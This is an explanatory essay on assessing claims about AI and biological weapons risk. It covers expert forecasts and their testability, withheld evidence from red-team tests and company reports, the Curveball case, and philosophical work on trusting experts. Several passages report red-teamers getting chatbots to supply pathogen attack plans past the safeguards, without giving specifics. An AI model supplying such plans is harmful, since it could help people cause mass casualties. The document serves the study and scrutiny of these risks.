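Part of the explanation may be that people thought a model's ability to beat virologists on a test was more closely linked to its ability to guide a beginner through lab work than it is. Someone who assumes that a model with the first ability also has the second will expect both to arrive together, fairly late. The high test scores came early, but the practical help lagged behind. This is only a guess, because the forecasts came from different surveys and there is just one trial to compare with the test.

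Underestimating AI's progress on tests is the better established of the two errors. The Forecasting Research Institute says that benchmark results in general have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. This record is a reason to doubt a specialist who says in 2026 that AI is five years from passing some written test. The evidence for the laboratory error comes from a single trial, and a repeat might reverse the finding.

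Dangerous knowledge seems to have become available sooner than experts expected, but to have been less useful to beginners. These errors do not cancel out, because how much each should change an estimate of the risk depends on who would be attempting an attack.

### Why the risk figures can hardly be tested

Forecasts of an epidemic are much harder to check than forecasts of a trial. If the yearly risk is p and stays the same, the chance of n years without an event is

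P(no event in n years) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the two figures from the 2025 study. The likelihood ratio in the last column is how many times more probable the quiet years are if the lower figure is right than if the higher one is.

| Years without an event | Chance at 0.3% a year | Chance at 1.5% a year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 1.13 |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 1.8 |
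| 100 | 74% | 22% | 3.4 |
| 190 | 56% | 6% | 10 |

If someone initially thought the two figures equally likely, a quiet decade would raise their probability for the lower one to only 53%. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 10, which many people would regard as strong evidence, would take about 190 quiet years. The experts forecast only 2028, and one quiet year gives a ratio of just 1.01.

An epidemic would be far stronger evidence than a year without one. An epidemic is five times as likely in any given year under the higher figure as under the lower one, and it would take about 133 years without an epidemic to offset the evidence from one.

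This arithmetic also makes sceptics' forecasts look better than they are. If the annual risk of such an epidemic is 1.5%, someone who predicts every year that there won't be one will be right 98.5% of the time. Critics of the 2008 commission were right that its forecast lacked support, and events since then have fit their view. But we should expect a long run of correct predictions that nothing will happen whether the risk is very small or only fairly small.

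Even an epidemic might not settle the argument, because experts could disagree about its cause, as they have about Covid. The 2022 tournament's question about laboratory leaks allowed for this. A panel of experts would estimate the probability that each outbreak had come from a laboratory, and an estimate of 30% would count as 0.3 of an event. This is a sensible compromise, but it means scoring one set of expert judgements against another.

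An epidemic would not necessarily be much evidence about AI either, because the survey that accompanied the Active Site trial included accidents in "human-caused". A leak from a laboratory whose staff had never used a chatbot would count in favour of the higher figure, although it would have nothing to do with the reasons for raising the estimate.

Past attacks don't give forecasters a reliable starting rate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* counts 18 actual or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, or about 20% a year. But most came before the Biological Weapons Convention, from countries that have since given up their programmes. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who counted only attacks large enough to meet the question's definition usually arrived at a rate of zero. Both rates are based on real history, but neither would be a good forecast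 for 2028.

Regulators are starting to ask for such numbers anyway. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act tells companies to model severe risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define the term. There is no consensus on what those methods are. Jackson and colleagues also note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking calibration for yearly risks below 1% would take hundreds of forecasts on separate events, and this field has far fewer.

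People can learn more from questions that resolve sooner. Williams suggests asking how many DNA companies will screen their orders voluntarily, how often diseases will be caught passing from animals to people, and how well AI will understand biology. The forecasts of the Active Site trial were of this kind, and people learned more from them in a few months than from the Lugar survey in 20 years. But such forecasts cannot show whether someone who is good at short-run questions is also good at estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-run questions, and Williams considers it an open question whether their skill carries over to longer-run ones.

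## How can a claim be checked when the evidence is withheld?

Forecasters at least publish their numbers. Some of the most alarming claims about AI and biology are much harder for outsiders to check, because the people making them will not show their evidence or are not allowed to.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Some evidence is an information hazard, meaning that publishing it could help someone cause harm. A specialist who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous virus has a good reason not to publish the answer. But then other biologists can't tell whether the answer was accurate or just sounded convincing. Specialists can show less of their evidence when a claim is more frightening, so the claims that most need criticism get the least of it.

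State secrecy protects intelligence sources and keeps enemies from learning what a government knows. It also limits criticism to people with a security clearance, and officials decide who gets one. Moulange, for example, has not seen the classified evidence he cites.

Commercial confidentiality covers unreleased models, customers' conversations and test questions, which lose their value if a model has seen them. It also lets a company choose which results to publish, and the company's contracts may stop an outside tester from correcting it in public.

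The fact that someone has withheld an answer is itself very weak evidence that the answer is dangerous. Suppose a careful specialist would withhold 95% of chatbot answers that really are dangerous and 80% of those that only look dangerous. If the two kinds are equally common, the chance that a withheld answer is dangerous is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

That is only slightly better than chance. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking reassuring claims, such as a company's statement that a withheld conversation was harmless.

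### The box at the White House

In spring 2023, Rocco Casagrande took a small black box of test tubes to a briefing for White House officials. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Anthropic had hired Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, to spend more than 150 hours testing whether Claude would give out harmful biological information. Anthropic let him brief the government but declined to say more about the findings when Semafor asked for its article *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023).

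Published accounts of the demonstration differ on which chatbot was used and who prepared the box. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024) quotes a Bloomberg article in which Claude suggested the pathogen, Kevin Esvelt bought the DNA and Casagrande assembled the box. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt consulted ChatGPT and packed the box himself, and a colleague took it to the meeting. Both accounts may be partly right, since Esvelt could have used more than one chatbot. But outsiders can hardly check what a chatbot said without knowing which one it was.

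Outsiders can be fairly sure that the briefing took place and that Esvelt bought the DNA. They don't know which pathogen it was for, whether the recipe was correct or whether a search engine would have produced the same one. The purchase is also weak evidence about what a stranger could buy, because a seller has more reason to trust an MIT professor.

Bloomberg mentioned that the materials were not infectious without technical laboratory work. The chemist who blogs as Chemjobber thought Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. The comparison is unfair, because DNA with the right sequence is much closer to a virus than a steak is. But Chemjobber had a point about the audience, because the tubes made the danger vivid to officials, most of whom probably had no way to judge how much work it would take to turn the contents into a working virus.

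### The conversations of April 2026

For its 2026 article, The New York Times obtained more than a dozen chatbot conversations from specialists who test AI models. David Relman, whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before release, told the paper that the chatbot had given him a plan for an attack, including answers to questions he had not thought to ask.

Relman asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and other details, and a confidentiality agreement stops him from naming the company. Outsiders therefore can't ask the same model similar questions or ask the company whether his account is fair. They also can't check his claim that the company added some safeguards after his tests but that these were insufficient.

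Esvelt did name the companies whose chatbots he had questioned, so reporters could ask them to respond. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found the information in his Gemini conversations publicly available and harmless.

The chatbot could have added something even if Google is right that the information was public. Perhaps nobody had put the facts together into a plan, or a beginner would never have picked them out from the mistakes around them. Anthropic has made much the same argument, pointing out that the internet is full of contradictory information and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck. Comparing the chatbot's answers with what people find using only a search engine would test Google's claim, but neither Google nor the newspaper reported doing this.

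The newspaper did show the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the ideas "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus but worried about experienced people using AI.

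Such experts can judge whether an answer is plausible, but they can't learn from a selection of transcripts how often a chatbot gives such answers. Esvelt has been questioning chatbots since at least 2023, and he chose which conversations to share. The same handful of transcripts could have come from a chatbot that gave a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts or from one that did so every other time. Specialists could publish the number of attempts without helping an attacker.

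### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) withholds the scientists' names, institutions and countries. The company explained that identifying people who may have done nothing wrong could endanger them.

Many readers learned of the cases from Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, which called them "potential plots". The headline and the quoted phrase are both stronger than the evidence. Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it did not block most of the work when it happened. Its filters stopped the requests in one case and restricted a second researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. In a third case, Claude drafted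 a whole grant application in about an hour.

The other two projects, on venoms and toxins, went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, not to stop experts from studying new compounds that might become medicines. It later banned the accounts. In these two cases, it said this was because the researchers had used Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, so the bans are not findings of biological misuse.

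Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic holds the conversations. They can at least see that the company drew a restrained conclusion, since it did not take the cases as evidence that Claude was about to enable an attack. It also searched 30 days of activity by what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 35 it found worrying, or how it decided which institutions were adversarial.

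Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it had checked. That may well be sensible, but only Anthropic has seen the evidence for this policy, which it would run itself.

Two former officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, read the report before publication. Weber, who had been responsible for biological defence at the Pentagon, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic had not made so strong a claim. The public can't tell whether Weber had other knowledge to support his view or read more into the cases than the evidence allows.

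### When a company judges its own model

A threshold judgement is an AI company's decision about whether a model has reached a danger level defined in the company's safety policy. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had reached the level for help with known biological weapons, but not the level for help with novel ones.

Outsiders can read the policy and test results the company publishes, including summaries of its trials with people. They can also see whether a new model refuses more questions about biology. But the company writes the definition, chooses the tests and announces the conclusion, and outsiders can't read most of the test questions and answers or find out how staff argued over a borderline result.

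A company's claim that its model has not reached a danger level needs more scrutiny than a claim that it has. A company that says its model has reached the level usually has to add safeguards that cost money and annoy customers, so it has little reason to say so falsely, although the announcement also advertises how capable the model is. Saying that the model has not reached the level lets the company avoid those safeguards, and a mistake might never be discovered. This claim is also harder to check for novel weapons, because nobody has a list of correct answers for a weapon that doesn't exist.

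Anthropic wrote in its September report that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models to be well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. This can be consistent with the verdict that the novel weapons level has not been reached, if that level requires more than meaningful help. Still, "not reached" could mean either that a model is far below the level or that the tests can't show whether it has reached it. A company could say which it means without revealing anything dangerous.

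### The laboratories that did not exist

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His case depended largely on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who claimed to be a chemical engineer and to have seen the laboratories. Vogel (2008) reports in *'Iraqi Winnebagos™ of death'* that all of Powell's evidence about the laboratories was discredited within a year. Curveball publicly admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

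Kathleen Vogel, a biological chemist who turned to studying how people assess weapons, re-examined the case in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). Her explanation, according to Patel's (2013) write-up of her talk on the book, is that Curveball's technical details so impressed the technical analysts that they did not look for further confirmation. Analysts who knew more about people and politics than about equipment might have raised doubts about him, but they worked separately.

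Another government was handling Curveball, and US intelligence officers never interviewed him before the war, according to OODA Loop's summary of an account by officials and congressional experts. The Americans therefore relied on another agency's notes of what one man had said.

The presidential commission that investigated the failure also mentioned that contractors had replicated the Iraqi design and found that "it works", as noted in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, looked into this and concluded that apparently nobody had built or tested anything, and that there had only ever been drawings.

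Even a working replica would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible, not that Iraq had one. Likewise, a virologist who finds a chatbot's plan plausible has not shown that anyone is trying to carry it out.

The US intelligence agencies responded to the failure partly by recruiting more scientists, the same kind of experts who had believed Curveball's story. In 2006 they set up a group of outside biologists to advise them. Vogel, in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, found no sign that the group included historians or social scientists.

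Vogel's explanation is convincing because the missing checks were so ordinary. Somebody needed to ask who the source was, who had met him and whether anyone else could confirm his story. Those questions require no biology, and they also apply to a specialist who describes a frightening conversation with an unnamed chatbot. Vogel does have a professional interest in governments consulting people like her, and a few sociologists might not have stopped an administration that wanted a war. At her talk she accepted that politics affects analysis.

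### Partial remedies

Researchers can register a study's main measure in advance, as Active Site did for its 2025 laboratory trial, so they can't choose one to suit the results. An expert who questions chatbots could do something similar by leaving the questions and marking scheme with a third party, then publishing how many answers passed. Registration doesn't show that the questions were good. It also can't help with evidence that nobody planned to collect, such as Anthropic's five cases.

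Anyone who withholds a file can publish its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The code reveals almost nothing about a long document, but if the file is released later, anyone can use the code to confirm that nobody has altered it. This doesn't prove that its contents are true.

Outsiders can sometimes repeat a withheld test. Nearly three years after the White House demonstration, reporters at The New York Times got ChatGPT to discuss the same virus. They confirmed a gap in the safeguards without trusting the word of Esvelt or OpenAI, but did not show that the answers would have helped anyone. Such checks are harder once a company has changed or withdrawn the model. Google, for instance, replied that Esvelt's conversations came from an earlier version of Gemini.

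Independent researchers can also recheck the original evidence, but only if they have access to it. Rodriguez and colleagues had access to the conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial and rechecked them in 2026. As far as is publicly known, nobody has independently reanalysed the conversations behind the four cases in this section.

Researchers can publish their methods and withhold only the dangerous parts. A 2025 study in *Science* reported a weakness in the software that DNA companies use to screen orders, and a fix for it. The researchers left the sensitive data with a non-profit that decides who may see it. Other scientists can therefore check the work, although a critic without a recognised institution may struggle to get access. Anthropic's September report is also redacted, but it gives much less detail about its methods. Without naming any scientists, the company could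 have explained how it selected the five cases and how often its filters wrongly block or allow requests.

Reviewers with special access can examine evidence that would be unsafe to publish. Weber and Monarez are the closest recent example, but Volz says they reviewed the report and does not say that they saw the conversations behind it. A stronger review would include a known sceptic, let the reviewers choose conversations at random and allow any of them to publish a disagreement. When the evidence is classified, even good reviewers may be unable to explain their conclusion to the public.

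Governments can test models themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute does. Its American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report growing calls to replace the voluntary American system with government review. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

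The White House does not plan to publish its new framework for evaluating advanced models, according to Axios reporting that Techdirt quotes. If so, people could hear that a model had passed without knowing what the evaluation required, and they would have to trust the government instead of the company.

A government also needs staff who can understand the results. About 30 people worked on biological security at the White House by the end of President Biden's term. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody there worked on it full time, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post. By August 2026 the administration was trying to rebuild its defences, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Until the government has enough specialists, it will have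 to ask the companies what their results mean, or ask outside testers, whom the same companies often pay.

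## How should an outsider weigh a confident claim?

Someone who has read everything companies and governments are willing to publish will still find that qualified people disagree. Philosophers have studied how such a reader can decide whom to believe, though mostly in other sciences.

### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts disagree and knows too little about the subject to judge the dispute directly. Goldman thought the novice could do better than the "blind" trust that another philosopher, John Hardwig, had attributed to laypeople who rely on experts. The novice could look at five kinds of evidence about the experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how third parties rate them (including through degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

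Goldman thought track records might be the most useful evidence for a novice judging experts. Few people can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A novice can therefore recognise an astronomer who is repeatedly right without learning any astronomy. In AI biosecurity, novices can seldom check predictions this way. Some forecasts of test scores and laboratory trials can already be checked against results, but nobody has a useful record of forecasting AI-enabled epidemics, so track records are almost no help to a novice judging the largest claims.

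Outsiders also have trouble judging experts by their arguments. Goldman accepted that a novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other never does, which is some evidence of who knows more. He gave less weight to speed and polish, because a well-coached witness can have both. In this field, a specialist may have to stay silent for safety reasons, as SecureBio does about its simple route to causing harm, and an outsider can't tell from the silence whether the specialist has a good answer or a weak one.

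Agreement counts only if the people who agree might have caught a mistake. Goldman showed this with a calculation, which in simplified form is

odds after two experts agree = odds before × (a₁ ÷ b₁) × (a₂ ÷ b₂)

An expert's claim is stronger evidence the more likely the expert is to make it if it is true than if it is false. The same applies to a second expert's agreement. Suppose a virologist would call a laboratory step easy 80% of the time if it were easy and 40% of the time if it were not. Her opinion doubles the odds that it is easy. If a colleague tries the step and would agree with her 90% of the time when she is right and 45% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement doubles the odds again. If he simply trusts her and would agree 90% of the time either way, his agreement adds nothing.

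A colleague who looks hard for flaws in an expert's reasoning and finds none adds some evidence by agreeing with her, even if he doesn't repeat her work. But when the two know each other well, it is hard to tell whether he has tested her claim or only repeated it. Emily Soice, whose 2023 study of chatbots lacked a control group, co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey with Righetti and Donoughe. In his own estimate of epidemic risk, Righetti thanked Donoughe, Esvelt, Sandbrink and Anjali Gopal. They may have criticised one another's work severely, but an outsider can't tell that from author lists and acknowledgements.

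Credentials help less here than in most subjects, because no single degree covers the whole risk chain.

Interests are the easiest of the five to check. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He worried more about bias across a whole field, such as researchers habitually overstating their evidence to attract money, because a novice would then have few neutral people to ask. That worry is hard to dismiss here because one funder supports so many AI-biosecurity specialists.

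### Anderson's more hopeful list

Anderson (2011) argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and web access could judge which scientists to trust. She says they should check for expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility, which means answering to other researchers for one's claims. They should then find out whether the trustworthy experts agree.

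Anderson offers a ladder for judging expertise, with laypeople at the bottom, scientists from other fields some way up, and active researchers and leaders in the field at the top. The ladder works for climate science, her main example, because it is clear which field is relevant. But in AI biosecurity, a leading virologist would be at the top for questions about growing a virus and near the bottom for questions about what next year's LLMs will do.

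Anderson's test of responsibility works better. She imagines someone who denies evolution and says there are no fossils of intermediate species. A palaeontologist describes a series of whale ancestors with shrinking hind legs, and the denier just repeats the claim. A listener can see that this is not an answer without knowing any palaeontology. In the same way, a listener can notice when someone keeps citing the Active Site trial as proof that LLMs don't help novices but never responds to the point that only nine people finished. Anderson also counts it against scientists if they withhold data "for no good reason", but biologists sometimes have a very good reason, because the data could help someone cause harm.

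Agreement on climate change was easy to find. Anderson cites a 2004 survey of research papers in which 75% accepted that people were warming the planet, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Nobody has a comparable count for the size of AI's biological risk, and the literature is too small and too new for such a count to mean much. Anderson advises suspending judgement on questions that experts have not settled. A Reuters Institute paper (2026) on how journalists should handle conflicting experts also discusses where the "consensus model" fails.

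### Can a novice really do this?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that these tests work when people most need them. A well-prepared lobbyist can answer objections as smoothly as a scientist, and often more smoothly. Outsiders also struggle to check whether experts depend too much on one another, because all scientists rely on colleagues whose work they couldn't repeat, and only someone who knows the field can judge how much reliance is healthy. Levy thinks people mostly use the tests to extend the trust they already have, so someone who starts by trusting the wrong experts will use the tests to find others like them.

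Experts commit epistemic trespassing when they make confident judgements outside their own field. Levy thinks novices do something similar when they apply the tests. Experts in AI biosecurity can hardly avoid trespassing, since the subject covers several fields.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues against giving experts special trust, because they are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices and their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This is a serious objection to relying on anyone's estimate of the chance of an epidemic, but a weak objection to relying on a model's reported test score, because other people can rerun the test.

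One reply to Levy comes from Johnny Brennan, another philosopher, who suggests that people can improve by examining how they choose experts. A reader who finds a sceptic's statement reassuring could ask whether they would have accepted an equally short argument for alarm. Readers can also make some checks without knowing biology. The pseudonymous critic of 2023 noticed the missing control groups by following citations, and one of the researchers accepted the point.

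But Levy is right that people can read a study without understanding it. Someone who knows nothing about statistical power, for example, may conclude from the Active Site trial that LLMs were no help. Outsiders can more reliably judge how far a claim goes beyond its evidence than which of two experts is right.

### Seven steps, in order

1. Decide whether the claim is about capability, uplift, risk or policy. If a sentence contains more than one of these, take them separately.
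2. Name the AI system, the person who would use it and the date. Nobody can check a claim about "AI" that leaves out all three.
3. Find the study, and compare what it measured with what the speaker said about it.
4. Match the speaker's expertise to the step of the risk chain in question.
5. Look for support from people who used different evidence or tried to find fault with the original.
6. Check who gains if people believe the claim.
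7. Ask what result would change the speaker's mind.

The steps about the claim come before those about the speaker because they are quicker and depend less on judging character. Short summaries often lose an important qualification. For example, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) opens by describing Anthropic's five cases as users asking Claude for help "enhancing pathogens or toxins". A reader who stopped there would miss that Anthropic had accused none of them of meaning harm. If no study supports the claim, it is the speaker's opinion, and its value depends mainly on the later steps.

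Interests come late in the assessment because they can make someone's word less reliable but don't change whether a trial had a control group. They are often easy to find. For instance, the Federation of American Scientists states in its 2026 report that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the work. That funding is a reason to look at how the organisers chose their contributors, but not to ignore what the contributors wrote.

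An outsider who suspects a motive still doesn't know whether the claim is true. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks whether AI insiders' warnings about human extinction are accurate or a way to hype their products before a sale of shares. She says she doesn't know, and guesses that the truth is somewhere in the middle. She may be right, but a middle position needs evidence as much as the claims on either side of it.

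### A headline about pandemics

In July 2025 TIME published an article headlined *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*. In the print magazine, Perrigo (2025) wrote in *In the Loop* that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier.

This claim is about the risk from "today's AI", which in practice meant o3 and similar models, when the user could be anyone. The study behind it is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 46 experts, whose median risk estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test.

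The headline compares 2025 with 2024, but the surveyed experts compared two imagined versions of 2028. They also answered before anyone had told them that AI could pass the test. TIME's reporter combined their answers with the later test result. That inference is unreliable because people may not react to such news as they had predicted.

The headline also leaves out the words "human-caused", although the article includes them. The omission makes a large difference because most pandemics have natural causes. If a natural pandemic of similar size had, say, a 2% chance of starting each year, a fivefold rise in the human-caused risk would raise the total annual risk from about 2.3% to about 3.5%, making pandemics about one and a half times as likely rather than five times.

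TIME made a smaller mistake about safeguards. It reported that they could bring the risk "back down to 0.4%", implying a drop from 1.5%. The 0.4% comes from a different scenario, in which the risk without safeguards was 1.25%. The mistake is understandable, because the abstract of the Forecasting Research Institute's study also mixes the two scenarios.

The experts knew a good deal about biology, but the fivefold figure also depended on what a test score implied about AI, and most of them had misjudged how soon AI would pass the test. TIME's article acknowledged this and warned that rare events are difficult to forecast. A TIME newsletter called the results "the first hard numbers" on how experts thought AI might have changed the risk, but the numbers measure only the experts' opinions.

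The article cited warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic as support. Those warnings are not fully independent of the survey, since both companies have used SecureBio's tests and a SecureBio scientist co-wrote the survey. TIME also had an interest, because it had the study exclusively and a fivefold rise makes a good headline. But it told readers that Donoughe was both a co-author and the person who had tested the models.

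The article also named a result that could change people's minds. The institute planned to survey the same experts again to see whether they had raised their estimates as they said they would. The closest result so far comes from its later survey of different people, whose median estimate was still 0.3%.

A reader may reasonably believe that in early 2025 many specialists would have seen a high score on this test as a sign of much greater danger, and that AI achieved the score years before most of them expected. It is also reasonable to believe that AI has somewhat raised the risk of a human-caused epidemic, but the survey gives no good reason to believe the increase is fivefold.

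### A warning from a scientist who tested chatbots

Donoughe's own warning in the TIME article is a separate claim to assess. He said that because of AI, the expertise needed to cause a pandemic deliberately "could become accessible to many, many more people."

His team had tested how well models answered troubleshooting questions, which is evidence of capability, but his warning was about uplift, because expertise becomes accessible only if people can use the answers. He was speaking about the models of spring 2025 and, according to the article, about amateurs. The warning said "could become" without giving a date, so it can never turn out to be false. A reader can make it more useful by asking whether amateurs were getting much further in a laboratory by a particular year.

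The Virology Capabilities Test is good evidence for the part of the claim about capability. TIME went further when it reported that chatbots could now give amateurs accurate troubleshooting advice. Virologists wrote the test's questions, so it left out the hardest part for an amateur, which is recognizing what has gone wrong and describing it.

Donoughe is better qualified than most to make this claim. He is a former laboratory biologist who helped build the test, so he knows what troubleshooting involves and what the scores mean. His experience is less helpful for estimating how many people want to cause a pandemic, and he didn't give TIME a figure for that.

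The scores have independent support because other groups can repeat the test, but the claim of uplift has much less. The Active Site trial, the closest thing to a direct check, found no benefit on its main measure. Later work attributing that result to bad advice from the models comes partly from SecureBio, which employed Donoughe when he gave the warning. SecureBio also benefits if people take its test seriously, though a group that expected no danger would be unlikely to have built it.

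Donoughe did not tell TIME what would change his mind. His former colleagues have since made their position easier to test. If bad advice was holding novices back, novices with better models should do clearly better in a repeat of the trial. By Anderson's standard, responsible researchers behave this way after an awkward result. If a repeat with newer models also found little benefit, Donoughe's former colleagues would need to explain that too or give up some of their claim.

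A reader may reasonably believe that by April 2025 the best LLMs could answer hard laboratory questions better than most virologists under test conditions, and that this ability will eventually help some people do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. But as of July 2025, nobody had shown that it was already helping amateurs do such work.

The same steps are less conclusive when a tester won't describe the conversation or name the chatbot, as in some of the exchanges from 2026. Without a system or a study to examine, an outsider has to rely mostly on the tester's expertise and any independent reviews of the transcript.

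### A sceptic who says that information is not the bottleneck

Sceptics often argue that attackers lack materials, equipment and skill rather than information. David Bellamy, in the comparison of eight experts above, makes this argument with little qualification. Neil Ferguson, who directs a disease-modelling institute at Imperial College London, made it more cautiously after Anthropic published its five cases. Pickover quotes him in *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus* as saying that engineering a pathogen with AI still takes "quite technologically sophisticated actors", but that the barriers will fall over time.

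This is a claim about risk, although it sounds like one about laboratory work. It implies that better information would not make an attack much more likely, which does not follow even if skill is the bigger obstacle. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting the right information and, once it has it, a 5% chance of doing the work. Its overall chance of success is 2.5%. If AI guarantees that the group gets the information, that chance doubles to 5%. If the group already had a 90% chance of getting the information, its overall chance rises only from 4.5% to 5%.

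The sceptic therefore has to show that would-be attackers can already get correct information nearly every time. That may be true of a state laboratory, but it was not true of the novices in the Active Site trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that most of those with LLMs had a flawed plan for the DNA task. More than half of those with a workable plan also failed, so skill or patience was an obstacle too. The sceptic's statement is much more convincing if "information" means facts in published papers than if it means the right advice at the right moment.

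Several studies support some version of the claim. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that the evidence available in 2024 did not support popular concerns, but this is weaker than evidence that the concerns are wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with weapons scientists are better evidence about skill. They are also independent of the 2025 laboratory trial with undergraduates, because the scientists worked in secret programmes decades earlier and could not have influenced the participants. Agreement between such different kinds of evidence supports the claim more strongly than another opinion from the same workshop would.

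Speakers' expertise varies. Ferguson mainly studies how diseases spread, a later step in the chain than engineering a pathogen. His colleague Wendy Barclay, a professor of infectious disease, is closer to the laboratory work and was less dismissive. She told the same reporter that AI could "for sure" design viruses other than bacteriophages, and that the harm would depend on how much scientists knew about the virus.

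Sceptics also have interests, though these don't make their arguments wrong. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had authors at Cohere and one, Marie Pellat, at Mistral AI. Both companies let people download some of their models. Barclay argued against total bans on work with viruses, which would affect scientists like her.

The last step is the hardest for this claim. A sceptic should be able to say how many novices would have to succeed in a new trial before they considered information important. Some may reply that the next obstacle would still stop an attack, and they may be right. But someone who gives that reply each time an obstacle is overcome, without ever raising their estimate of the risk, is behaving like Anderson's evolution denier.

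A reader may reasonably believe that hands-on work was a serious barrier for beginners using mid-2025 AI, and that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. This doesn't mean that better information adds nothing to the risk, or that the barrier is as high for trained biologists or with newer models.

### Deciding what to do

All three appraisals leave the size of the risk open. Anderson's advice to suspend judgement about it is reasonable, but an official who puts off a decision has in effect decided to keep things as they are. The official can still act sensibly without settling the argument, by working out how much the disagreement matters to the decision.

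In the 2025 survey's scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus, the median expert thought safeguards would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. For an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, the smallest the question counted, the expected saving is

100,000 × (0.0125 − 0.004) = 850 deaths a year

The figure of 850 deaths prevented a year is an average over many imagined years, most of which would have no epidemic and no deaths to prevent. If the experts' probabilities are all ten times too high, the average falls to 85.

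Whether that discount changes the decision depends on what the safeguards cost. If a government will spend $10 million to prevent one death, the safeguards are worth up to $8.5 billion a year on the experts' figures and up to $850 million on the sceptic's. Both sides should then support the safeguards if they cost $300 million a year and reject them if they cost $20 billion. The argument about the experts' accuracy matters only if the cost is between $850 million and $8.5 billion.

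Safeguards can cause deaths, for example by slowing medical research. If they caused 200 extra deaths a year this way, they would still save lives overall by the experts' figures, but by the sceptic's they would cause more deaths than they prevented.

Working backwards from the cost of the safeguards is often easier. If they cost $1 billion a year, they are worthwhile unless the experts' figures are more than 8.5 times too high. An official can form a view on whether the figures are that inflated without knowing the true risk.

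The 850 deaths also depend on the scenario, which has not happened. Someone who trusts the experts completely but gives the scenario a 10% chance also arrives at 85 deaths, if the safeguards do nothing in other circumstances. Someone who applies both discounts arrives at 8.5. The 850 figure also covers a package of measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's package included compulsory DNA screening and a requirement that the most advanced AI models be closed, so that nobody outside the company could download them. People who want only one of these measures can't credit it with all 850 lives.

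This method is easy to abuse because anyone can invent a probability, and whoever picks the bigger number wins the argument. A campaigner might say that AI has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a disease that kills all 8 billion people. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, more than nine times the figure from the survey, and nobody can show that one in a million is wrong. An opponent could reply that restricting AI has a one-in-a-million chance each year of preventing the discovery that would have saved everyone from such a disease, which also comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

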